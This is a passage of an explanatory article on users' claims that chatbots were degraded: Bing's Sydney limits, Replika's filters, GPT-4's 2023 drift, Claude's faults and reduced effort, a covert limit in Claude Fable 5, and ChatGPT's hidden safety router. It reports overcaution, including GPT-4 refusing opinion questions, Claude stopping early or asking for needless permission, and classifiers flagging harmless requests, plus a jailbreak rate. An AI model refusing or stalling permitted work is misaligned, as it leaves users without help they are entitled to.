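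Some users tried to reach Sydney. One wrote on Reddit, "Please give us a sign that you're still there, Sydney." Bing treated the plea as a writing task and rewrote it as an enthusiastic blog post. Others founded a "Save Sydney" forum. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told The Verge that people there were "really irritated at us that we dialed it down", as quoted by OnMSFT. Ars Technica reported the complaint under the headline *Microsoft "lobotomized" AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren't happy*.

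Bing also got worse at practical tasks. Windows Latest (2023) called it "very dumbed down" after changes on Microsoft's servers, found that it could no longer create questionnaires for Google Forms, and noted that Microsoft had not made clear what it had changed.

Microsoft's April account describes limits on the product: a cap on conversation length, instructions in the metaprompt, and classifiers that could withhold a reply or steer the user to another topic. Fortune (2023) likewise reported on 22 February that the company had curbed Bing's emotional language mostly by restricting the length and time of conversations. None of Microsoft's posts from these weeks describes retraining the model to get rid of Sydney. Outsiders can't rule it out, because the company also said that it was changing the product daily and would "continue to tune our techniques", which could include retraining. But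 retraining isn't needed to explain what users saw. Clearing the conversation after five exchanges removes the text in which Sydney's manner built up, and either a line in the metaprompt or a classifier could have produced the refusals to discuss her.

Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day, and said that it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The limits reached 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to Digital Trends (2023), and 20 and 200 by the end of the month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). In the meantime, Microsoft added a setting that let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. It also said that it had corrected behaviour that "unnecessarily constrained responses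 or made them appear defensive", which supported the view of users who found the new Bing needlessly guarded.

### Replika and the Italian order

Replika users design a chatbot companion and can make it a friend, mentor or romantic partner. In early 2023, about 250,000 of the app's 2 million users paid for subscriptions, which included erotic roleplay. The chatbots stopped engaging in it at the start of February. Tong's March Reuters report, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, quotes their new reply to sexual suggestions: "Let's do something we're both comfortable with."

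Tong interviewed Travis Butterworth, who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and considered himself married to her. He called her "a shell of her former self" and said it broke his heart that she knew it. Another user, Andrew McCarroll, said that "they basically lobotomized my Replika" and that the person he knew was gone. Butterworth thought the isolation was the worst part, because he could not tell the people around him that he was grieving. On an internet forum, he met a woman who was mourning her own chatbot, and he said they exchanged messages reassuring each other that they were not crazy.

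Users had an obvious reason to suspect that a regulator had prompted the change. On 2 February the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had ordered Luka, the company that runs Replika, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order, Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), objected that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said outright that they were children. It also faulted the privacy policy and gave Luka 20 days to report what it was doing about these problems. The order applied only to Italy and did not tell Luka to remove erotic roleplay, but Luka removed it everywhere.

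Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Reuters that neither the Italian ban nor investors had played a part in the decision to add filters, and that the company wanted to set safety and ethical standards of its own accord. According to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, she said the company had been working on the filters long before the ban. The timing gives her account some support, since a company would struggle to build a worldwide filter in a day or two.

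A later document complicates her account. Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that concluded the investigation, summarises a letter in which Luka asked the authority to lift its order. Luka listed the steps it had taken with regard to the order, including restricting sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February 2023. The letter doesn't prove that the order caused the original removal, because companies tend to present whatever they have done as compliance when they want leniency, and to talk about their principles when they face angry customers.

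In a letter to the Garante on 31 March 2023, Luka described as a restriction a change that its customers knew as a restoration. A week earlier, it had let people who joined before 1 February return to their original Replikas, with erotic roleplay included, but had not given newer users that option. Kuyda said the company owed the earlier users their partners back "exactly the way they were". In June, Luka also promised not to offer sexual conversations in Italy once the service reopened there, and later that month the Garante suspended its order on conditions. The Garante ruled against Luka in April 2025 and fined it 5 million euros, according to its press release. Luka has challenged the decision in court.

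Kuyda and her customers also disagreed about what Replika had been selling. "We never promised any adult content," she told Reuters, and she said users had begun having conversations the app was not built for on their own. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said the company had put more emphasis on sexual roleplay once it saw that this could increase subscriptions. Users collected advertisements that seemed to promise erotic chats. Kuyda conceded that Luka had briefly advertised "NSFW" (not safe for work) pictures but did not regard them as sexual, because the figures were not fully naked. Whatever the company intended, some subscribers had good reason to think they had paid for the feature it removed.

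### Measuring the loss

Anecdotes about heartbroken users can make a small group look typical. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the reaction with two surveys of Replika users, an analysis of Reddit posts and two experiments.

The first survey asked 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit to rate eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. They rated Replika above a close friend on all three, but below a close family member. In the second survey, 120 users imagined that various things they valued would cease to exist. Their expected mourning, on a scale to 100, was 64 for their Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Their expected disappointment at losing Replika did not differ reliably from their disappointment at losing a favourite app or car. The difference was in mourning, which suggests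 that users meant something more than annoyance at losing a good product. Both surveys recruited through Replika communities, so the respondents were devoted users.

De Freitas and colleagues then collected the 12,793 posts that 3,784 users had made in Replika forums in January and February 2023. The average rose from 93 posts a day in the 33 days before the change to 374 a day in the 26 days that began with it on 3 February. Software sorted the posts by sentiment. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from about 24 to 60. The negative share of all posts grew from about a quarter to 38% and stayed high for nearly a month. There was no comparable shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023.

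Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Posts containing phrases from a list associated with poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts grew about fivefold, but only to 0.65%. The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, so the automatic labels are rough. But 60 of the 100 tied the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described the companion as lost altogether. Of another 100 posts, on serious subjects such as depression, 34 mentioned the writer's own struggles, and 32 of those linked the struggles to the change.

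These figures show that the update upset many regular posters. They can't show how Replika's 2 million users felt overall, because people who didn't mind the update had little reason to post. They also can't show whether posters who mentioned despair had a diagnosable condition.

De Freitas and colleagues believe that the distress came from "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research had found that people, including families of patients with degenerative brain diseases, judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and much less by surface features. Under this theory, a Replika that keeps its name, face and pink hair but rejects its partner no longer seems like the same individual to that partner.

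The first experiment tested this with 320 users of various companion apps. Each imagined an update after which the companion either stayed the same or became cold, lost interest in deep conversation and rejected attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that the company would let them go back to the original. In the second experiment, 302 users imagined an improved companion that either understood language and emotional context better, or could talk to thousands more people at once and was now deeply in love with more than 600 of them. Participants answered two questions on each of three topics, which were mourning, devaluation (thinking less of the product) and whether the companion's identity had changed.

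| Imagined update | Average mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, original available | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, original available | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Better understanding of language | 21 |
| In love with hundreds of others | 40 |

Participants saw a large change in the companion's identity when it turned cold, and the option to go back reduced this effect by only 12 points. Even with that option, they rated the change at 70, compared with 23 for a companion that had not changed. For the unchanged companion, the option seemed to raise the rating slightly. The researchers suggest that it made people suspect a hidden difference.

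A statistical analysis of the first experiment attributed about 31 points of extra mourning, nearly the whole effect of coldness on mourning, to the perceived change of identity, along with 37 points of devaluation. This evidence is weaker than it appears because De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned the coldness but not the belief that the companion had become someone else. They also measured that belief on the same page as the mourning, so participants who felt bereaved may have agreed more readily that the companion's identity had changed. They acknowledge that they departed from their preregistered analysis.

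The second experiment suggests that a change of identity alone does not cause much grief. Better language skills raised perceived identity change from 18 to 46 but mourning by only 8 points. The companion with hundreds of lovers scored not much higher for identity change, at 57, but participants mourned it nearly twice as much as the one with better language skills. They agreed that both updates were technical improvements. They seem to have minded losing their place in the relationship most.

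All of these participants were imagining an update, and most of those in the first experiment used a free app and thought of the companion as a friend. People like Butterworth, who had invested years and money, may well have reacted more strongly. In another study by the same researchers, a perceived change of identity led to more mourning among users who had invested more in the app.

### How well the metaphor fits

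Saying that a company has lobotomized a chatbot implies that the chatbot had a mind, that the company cut out part of that mind, that the damage is permanent, and that the chatbot is the victim.

Neither case offers good evidence of a mind. A model that picks up the tone of a conversation is likely to write about longing and freedom when a user invites it to. Readers told Ars Technica that they had used Bing to reach secret Microsoft documents or had helped it break free of its restrictions, but the model had invented all of these stories. Butterworth believed that Lily Rose knew what had happened to her. If Lily Rose wrote that she did, that is weak evidence, because a chatbot sold as "always on your side" would probably agree with a partner who told her she had changed.

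Users had known each chatbot as a character with a recognisably consistent manner. Testers in India had complained of similar behaviour from a Bing chatbot in November 2022, so one journalist's questions cannot have created Sydney. The word "lobotomized" implies that the loss of a character was an injury to a mind, and neither case supports that inference.

The surgery metaphor also fits Bing badly, since the documented changes did not alter the model but ended conversations before its familiar manner could develop. Replika is a closer match. Kuyda confirmed that Luka had added filters, and users reported that these sometimes blocked affection that was not erotic. Even people on the free version, who had never had erotic roleplay, said that their companion's personality had changed. But a filter screens the messages between a model and its user without changing the model. Butterworth sometimes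 saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again. He attributed this to code updates, but a filter that missed some messages would look much the same to him. However, Replika had at some point moved from OpenAI's GPT-3 to a smaller model that Luka could control more easily, so some of what users noticed may have come from a different model.

The claim of permanent damage proved wrong within weeks. Microsoft had quadrupled the limit on conversation length by the end of March, and Scott talked of letting users set their own metaprompt, which might bring back something like Sydney. Luka gave its earlier customers their companions back after seven weeks, which would have been impossible if it had destroyed whatever produced them. For new users and for Italians, though, the loss of erotic roleplay lasted. During those seven weeks, users who missed their Replikas did not know they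 would get them back. Their grief was real, as users' grief would be again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, and the first experiment suggests that even a promise of restoration would have relieved only part of it.

Every measured harm was to people. Some lost sleep over a companion, some lost money on a subscription, and some lost only a form of entertainment. In the lobotomy metaphor, the chatbot is the victim and its user is a concerned onlooker, whereas the complaint that a chatbot is "gaslighting" its user means that the user is the victim. McCarroll's sentence can imply harm to both, because he said the company had lobotomized *his* Replika.

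"Lobotomized" captures how the change felt from outside. After a lobotomy, the patient has the same face and name and still answers when spoken to, but the people who knew him miss the qualities they valued. Similarly, Replika's users opened the same app, found the same avatar, and got a stock phrase where they were used to affection. "Censored" would describe the blocked sentences but not the sense that somebody had changed, and "broken" would not convey that a company had done it on purpose.

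The word also conveys how abrupt the change was and how little say users had in it. Luka removed erotic roleplay without telling the people who paid for it, so they had to infer the rule change from their partners' refusals. Microsoft handled its conversation limits better, announcing them on the day they took effect, with a reason and figures. But it didn't announce that Bing would stop talking about itself, and this was the change that led people to ask on Reddit whether Sydney was still there.

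## "Nerfed": suspected secret downgrades of GPT-4 and Claude

Users who call a chatbot "nerfed" usually suspect that the company has secretly weakened it to make it safer or to save computing power. Unlike calling it "lobotomized", this is a claim about performance, which other people can test. Researchers tested the claim for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic investigated similar complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026. In each case something had changed, though often not what users suspected.

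### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the summer many enthusiasts were convinced that it had got worse. According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023), an alleged leak of the model's design came with a widely read claim that OpenAI had degraded it to save computing time and money. OpenAI denied this, and those who believed the claim saw the denial as gaslighting.

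In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to prove them right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI kept both versions of each model available to developers as dated snapshots, so the researchers could give them the same questions. These are some of the GPT-4 results from the revised version of the study.

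| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The two rows on code describe the same answers. The researchers had asked for code and nothing else, but the June model put formatting marks around it. A chat window uses these marks to show the code in a box, but a program that runs the reply directly will fail on them. With the marks removed, the June model's code was better than the March model's. Formatting also accounts for part of the June model's improvement on questions that combine several facts, because the software running that test often couldn't read the March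 model's replies.

### The prime-number test

The most alarming headlines came from the study's first version, which tested the models only on primes, so the right answer to questions like "Is 17077 a prime number?" was always yes. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. People shared this as a 95.2% drop, which the blog post *GPT-4 Isn't 95.2% Worse Now* disputed.

For the revised version, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers (whole numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves). The June model labelled almost every number composite, so its score depended on which numbers it was given. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' published breakdown.

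| Test set | Correct answers from June GPT-4 | Score | Score for always answering "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 12 | 2.4% | 0% |
| 500 composites | 499 | 99.8% | 100% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 511 | 51.1% | 50% |

If *p* is the share of primes in a test, the June model's expected score is

0.024*p* + 0.998(1 − *p*)

About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime. The June model, which had supposedly collapsed, would score about 89% on numbers drawn at random from that range, almost entirely by giving the same answer every time. The March model would score about 73%, assuming it did as well on the primes in the revised study as in the first version.

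Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, had spotted the problem in the first version and run their own test. They used 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that a model couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both were guessing. Given 19997, for example, the March model listed every prime it needed to try as a divisor, but did no division before declaring that none of them worked.

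Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that the models were "equally awful" is a little harsh on the March version. Chen and colleagues chose their composite numbers at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March model did use such clues. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June model ignored the same request and replied with a single word. Its answers averaged about 4 characters, compared with 638 for the March model. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the June model had stopped showing its work, which a user could reasonably have experienced as a loss of intelligence.

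### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor based their objection on a distinction between capability and behaviour. A capability is something a model can do given the right prompt, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mainly in pre-training, the first stage of training. This takes months for the largest models, and companies don't repeat it for the same model. Companies then adjust behaviour by fine-tuning, which is much cheaper and which they do regularly. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it. A model's behaviour should therefore vary a good deal between updates while its capabilities stay much the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought the study fitted this pattern.

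The objection refutes the claim that the study showed OpenAI making GPT-4 stupider. But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, users can still have problems. People work out by trial and error which prompts get good results, and those prompts can become useless overnight when the model's behaviour changes. If a capability now needs a different prompt, users who don't know that prompt have in effect lost the capability.

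In the study by Chen and colleagues, the clearest sign of a safety change was in GPT-4's refusals. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered fewer of them in June than in March, and its replies shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. In one example, the March model explained its refusal in a whole paragraph, while the June model only apologised and said it could not assist. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. The success rate of a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, also fell from 78% to 31%.

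GPT-4 was meant to refuse all 100 questions, so these results can't show whether it also refused harmless questions more often. The opinion questions, taken from public polls, are closer to ordinary use. In June the model refused most of them, in one case replying, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Users who complained that summer that GPT-4 refused more and explained less were therefore right, at least about questions like these. But GPT-3.5 answered slightly more of the sensitive questions in June than in March, so OpenAI had not tightened both models in the same way.

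The one-word answers about primes might also be a side effect of safety training, but the study offers no evidence for that. Chen and colleagues saw a different common factor: the June model followed instructions less exactly. When they asked for yes or no in square brackets, the March model complied 99.5% of the time and the June model 0.5%. The June model supplied the brackets but capitalised the answer.

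Some sceptics thought users had changed more than GPT-4 had. Willison (2023) suspected people were seeing more of its flaws now that the novelty had worn off. He thought the bigger story was that OpenAI did not publish proper notes on what it changed. James Zou, one of the researchers behind the study, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very hard to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse. The researchers could show that a model had changed, but they did not ask users what they had noticed.

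### Claude's faults in 2025

The three faults that Anthropic found in Claude in 2025 were unrelated to safety or style. The first, which misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, began on 5 August, and users began complaining early that month. Anthropic struggled to distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and did not start investigating until late August. On 8 September, nearly five weeks after the first fault began, it publicly confirmed two faults. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had already reported a separate fault that affected its Opus models for 56.5 hours. A blogger wrote "No, we weren't imagining it" in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025).

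The share of requests affected understates how many users met the fault. The misrouting hit 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but about 30% of people who used Claude Code while it lasted had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Programmers send many messages, so even a small risk per message adds up. In a simplified case where each message carried an independent 0.8% risk, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of meeting the fault. The actual risk was not independent, because once one message went to the wrong server, later ones tended to follow. It also rose sharply after 29 August, when Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers.

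The third fault affected how Claude chose each word. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most probable candidates, but a bug in the software that prepares code for Google's chips sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most probable word altogether. Whether this happened depended on things such as how many requests the chips were handling together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, which looks like ordinary random variation to a user.

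Anthropic's own tests missed all of this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints spiked on 29 August, the day of the server change, but Anthropic did not connect the two at the time.

That spike is better evidence than the complaints from early August. When fewer than one request in a hundred was misrouted, many of the people complaining must have been reacting to something else, such as Claude's ordinary mistakes. Users who said Claude was fine were also right about their own experience. On Amazon's cloud service, which runs the same models, the misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected almost none.

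### Claude's reduced effort in 2026

The following spring, users complained about a change that Anthropic had made deliberately. Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a setting called effort controls how much it writes. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster. Anthropic set the default effort to high when it brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February 2026, then lowered it to medium on 4 March.

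In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 working sessions with Claude on the code-sharing site GitHub. She called Claude "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. According to Claw Times, which relayed a report in The Register, the number of times Claude read code before making an edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2. A script that caught Claude stopping early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission had recorded no cases before 8 March and about 10 a day after that. Laurenzo also estimated that Claude's "thinking depth" had fallen 67% by late February.

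Laurenzo had kept her logs, and logs from before and after a change are much better evidence than memory. But the logs came from a single team, and Claude had written the report, including the line "Please give me back my ability to think". In the Hacker News discussion of *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, one commenter suggested that the team's code, written very quickly by dozens of AI agents, might have become too tangled for any model to work on.

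Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied in the same discussion. He said that Anthropic had begun hiding Claude's reasoning from the screen in February, and that this did not reduce the reasoning itself. Locally stored logs would no longer contain the reasoning, so anyone analysing them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He did confirm that since 9 February Opus 4.6 had set the length of its own reasoning, and that Anthropic had lowered the default effort in March. Users had seen a notice about the March change and could reverse it.

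A commenter who claimed to have written the report rejected this. The commenter wrote that Claude had reasoned at about a tenth of its former depth for a month, even at maximum effort, because Anthropic varied the amount of reasoning with server load. The commenter also said Anthropic hid the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Other users' experiments gave mixed results. One user raised the effort and stopped Claude from deciding how long to reason, and found that its old performance returned but the usage allowance ran out 40% faster. Another found that Claude still struggled with simple tasks at high effort.

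*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, offers an explanation for such mixed results. The company had restored high effort on 7 April and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff". It had also found a bug in a change made on 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it deleted reasoning at every turn until the session ended. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and added the short-lived instruction to write more briefly on 16 April.

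The bug could explain why some people still had problems after they raised the effort, since more reasoning doesn't help much if the software then discards it. It can't explain a decline in early March, for which the effort setting is a more likely cause. Neither explains whatever happened in late February. Cherny's point about hidden reasoning may explain part of the February figure, but not why Claude read fewer files, because the logs recorded that directly.

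Anthropic said in the same post that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is true of the model's weights, which did not change, but Anthropic had deliberately chosen a setting that gave "slightly lower intelligence" in its own tests. It said it did this because users faced long delays and were using up their allowances quickly. Many users suspected a shortage of computing power, and Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. Less reasoning saves Anthropic computing power whatever its motive, so outsiders cannot easily separate the two explanations.

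Anthropic's handling of the complaints made things worse. According to Nolan, the company first implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame, then that it had made some of the changes for their benefit, and only then admitted mistakes. Several users said they felt gaslit. One of them, the engineer Muratcan Koylan, said people had made users question the quality of their own work.

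### Claude Fable 5's hidden limit

In June 2026, it emerged that Anthropic had deliberately built a secret downgrade into Fable 5, limiting the model's help with building frontier language models. Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The company imposed it partly for safety, because it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It also had a commercial reason, since its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing products.

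When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it listed three other subjects with restrictions and promised to tell users whenever these took effect. It disclosed the fourth only in the 319-page system card. The LessWrong essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that Anthropic may have kept this restriction silent because attackers refine a jailbreak by watching whether each attempt triggers a block. But the essay also points out that silence stops honest users from reporting mistakes. Anthropic's classifiers had often flagged harmless requests, and complaints had helped to improve them, but a researcher who gets a weak answer and no notice doesn't know there is a mistake to report.

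Anthropic gave way within about a day. It apologised and warned users that the classifiers might flag more harmless requests while it refined them.

Independent tests of Fable 5 also show that a model's behaviour can differ widely from its capability. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions by one measure, but 56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher score would have been of little use to a biologist whose questions kept triggering the safeguards.

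### Telling the causes apart

Users who notice a decline can seldom see what lies behind it, but different causes leave different traces.

| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Claude's misrouted requests in 2025 | The same model works normally on another company's servers |
| Cost or speed setting | Claude Code's medium effort in 2026 | Quality returns when the user changes the setting back |
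| Safety change | GPT-4's refusals in June 2023 | The change is concentrated in sensitive subjects |
| Altered style | GPT-4's code formatting in June 2023 | The content is as good as before once the formatting is gone |
| Rising expectations | Possible in all of these cases | Old prompts still get answers as good as the old ones |

Most of these checks need a record of how the model used to answer. *ChatLog* (2023) built one by putting the same questions to ChatGPT every day or every month, which can show whether and when its answers changed. Few users have such a record. Claude Code deletes its session logs after 20 days unless the user changes the setting, so by April 2026 most people could compare the tool only with their memory of it. One commenter on Hacker News analysed his own messages instead and found that he was swearing at Claude about twice as often as before, which he said meant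 that either the model or his patience had degraded.

Regular testing can also miss a real fault. Another commenter responded to the complaints with a link to an independent tracker that showed no problem with Claude Code. But a tracker that runs short, fresh tasks would not have triggered a bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic's own tests missed that bug too, and the company credited users with helping it find the problems by sending feedback or posting reproducible examples.

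Complaints have been most reliable when many people reported a decline at the same time and could say what had got worse. The spike of August 2025 and Laurenzo's logs pointed to real problems. Users were worse at identifying the cause. A Reddit post titled *AMD AI directors analysis confirms lobotomization of Claude* blamed the decline on the hiding of Claude's reasoning, but Cherny said this changed only what appeared on the screen. People who thought OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse at mathematics to save money relied on a test that couldn't show it. Safety measures explain GPT-4's shorter and more frequent refusals in 2023, but none of the problems that Anthropic identified in Claude in 2025 or the spring of 2026.

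Fable 5 came closest to what "nerfed" is supposed to mean, because it had a hidden limit. People learned of the limit by reading the system card within hours of the release, and might never have found it by using the model. After Anthropic made the limit visible, a commenter on the LessWrong essay was switched to a weaker model while checking the mathematics in a research paper. He thought the weaker model's work was so good that he would not have known about the switch without the notice.

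## ChatGPT's unannounced switching between models in 2025

In September 2025, ChatGPT began sending some emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had chosen, without a notice in the conversation. Users worked this out from changes in tone and from data in their browsers, and many accused OpenAI of deceiving them. OpenAI had announced the plan on its website more than three weeks earlier.

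### From announcement to outcry

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) set out the company's safety plans for the next 120 days. Most of the post concerned parental controls and advice from doctors, but in one paragraph the company wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its only example was a conversation where the system detected "signs of acute distress". The post did not mention whether users would be able to see the switch.

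Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted to "treat our adult users like adults". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) describes this as a promise that OpenAI later broke. Lex, a ChatGPT user, traces the router's discovery to a thread posted on X on 27 September, whose author had found technical data showing that ChatGPT was sending messages to "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model that OpenAI had not documented.

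Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, posted an explanation about ten hours later, judging by the times encoded in the two posts' ID numbers. Wu, who uses universal time, dates it to 27 September, while Lex dates it to the 28th. In the text Willison reposted, Turley acknowledged "strong reactions to 4o responses" and compared the switch to ChatGPT's existing practice of sending harder questions to reasoning models. He presented the test as something OpenAI had already mentioned, but said it covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which sounded much broader than acute distress.

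Lex took the difference as a sign that OpenAI was justifying the router after the fact. The two statements are compatible, since the September post gave acute distress only as an example. But few readers of that post would have expected a switch after telling the chatbot that its answer was amazing, as happened in one case Lex recorded.

By 30 September, Tech Edition (2025) had reported a wave of criticism and embedded a Reddit post titled "Openai has been caught doing illegal". Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes a subscriber who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers and a model picker that's now basically UI theater". But many experts and users welcomed the safety features, according to the news report *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

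On 3 October OpenAI began sending sensitive messages from people using GPT-4o or another non-reasoning model to GPT-5 Instant, which could reply sooner than the reasoning model used before. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to handle signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

The anger lasted into November, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about its new model, GPT-5.1. The Decoder reported that the thread drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, many about the router. Users said that complaints about work and fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games had triggered it. OpenAI staff answered only a small fraction of the comments. The Decoder noted that this forum attracts unusually engaged users and that most people who use ChatGPT never choose a model.

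### How the switch worked and what users could see

ChatGPT already had a router, introduced with GPT-5 in August, that chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* lists the factors behind that choice: the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switched models themselves. In September, it also began using the router to detect sensitive messages, even from people who had chosen a particular model.

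Suppose a user has selected GPT-4o and writes that her manager humiliated her in a meeting. Before any model answers, software checks the message for signs of a sensitive topic. If it finds enough, it sends the message and the conversation so far to the more cautious model, whose reply appears in the same window as all the others. Otherwise, GPT-4o replies. When the user then asks for a soup recipe, the check finds nothing and GPT-4o takes over again. Because the cautious reply is now part of the conversation, GPT-4o may continue in the same tone for a while. OpenAI has not published which signs the software checks for or how strong they must be.

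ChatGPT did not alert users in the conversation when it switched models. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* warned that the model could change without the user noticing, and Nield found no way to turn the switching off. By November, some replies carried the label "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", which showed that a different model had answered but not why.

Turley had said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. But the router evaluated each message separately, so the model that answered "Which model are you?" might not be the one that wrote the suspicious reply. Lex also found that questions about the chatbot's own character could trigger the switch, so asking might itself bring in the safety model.

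The better evidence came from technical data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser but doesn't display. In Lex's records, this data included the name of the model behind each reply. Lex collected 48 exchanges, used an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to sort them, and published the raw data. Lex, who called the chatbot Nexus, twice asked it to condense an answer. GPT-5 handled "Distil that last reply for me", but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to gpt-5-chat-safety.

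Lex concluded that the router was screening for affection rather than risk. One pair of messages can't establish that, because they differ in both the compliment and the name, and the router may also have taken earlier messages into account. Sending each version many times in fresh chats would have been a fair test. Lex's explanations of why the router reacted to particular phrases are guesses, because the data records each switch but not the reason for it.

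Lex's messages were also meant for GPT-5 Auto, the setting in which ChatGPT chooses between models anyway. They show that a hidden safety model existed and that harmless messages could reach it. They don't show OpenAI overriding a user's choice of GPT-4o, but OpenAI had announced that it would do so, and in the November discussion on Reddit, people who had selected GPT-4o complained of getting replies labelled as another model's. Not every unexplained switch was about emotions. The Decoder reported that users had also identified a second hidden model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to take over when a request might be illegal.

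### Why innocent people outnumber those in crisis

Even an accurate detector will flag mostly the wrong people if what it detects is rare. Suppose 0.15% of a million users show signs of crisis in a given week, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
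| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 11,300 people, of whom about 12% are in crisis. The other 88% have reason to think that the system has misjudged them. If *p* is the share of users in crisis, *d* the share of those the detector catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags, the proportion of flagged people who are in crisis is

*pd* / (*pd* + *f*(1 − *p*))

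The figure of 0.15% is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two error rates are assumptions, because OpenAI has not published the router's real ones, and the result depends heavily on them. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, 57% of the people it flagged would be in crisis, but if it wrongly flagged 5% of them, that share would fall below 3%.

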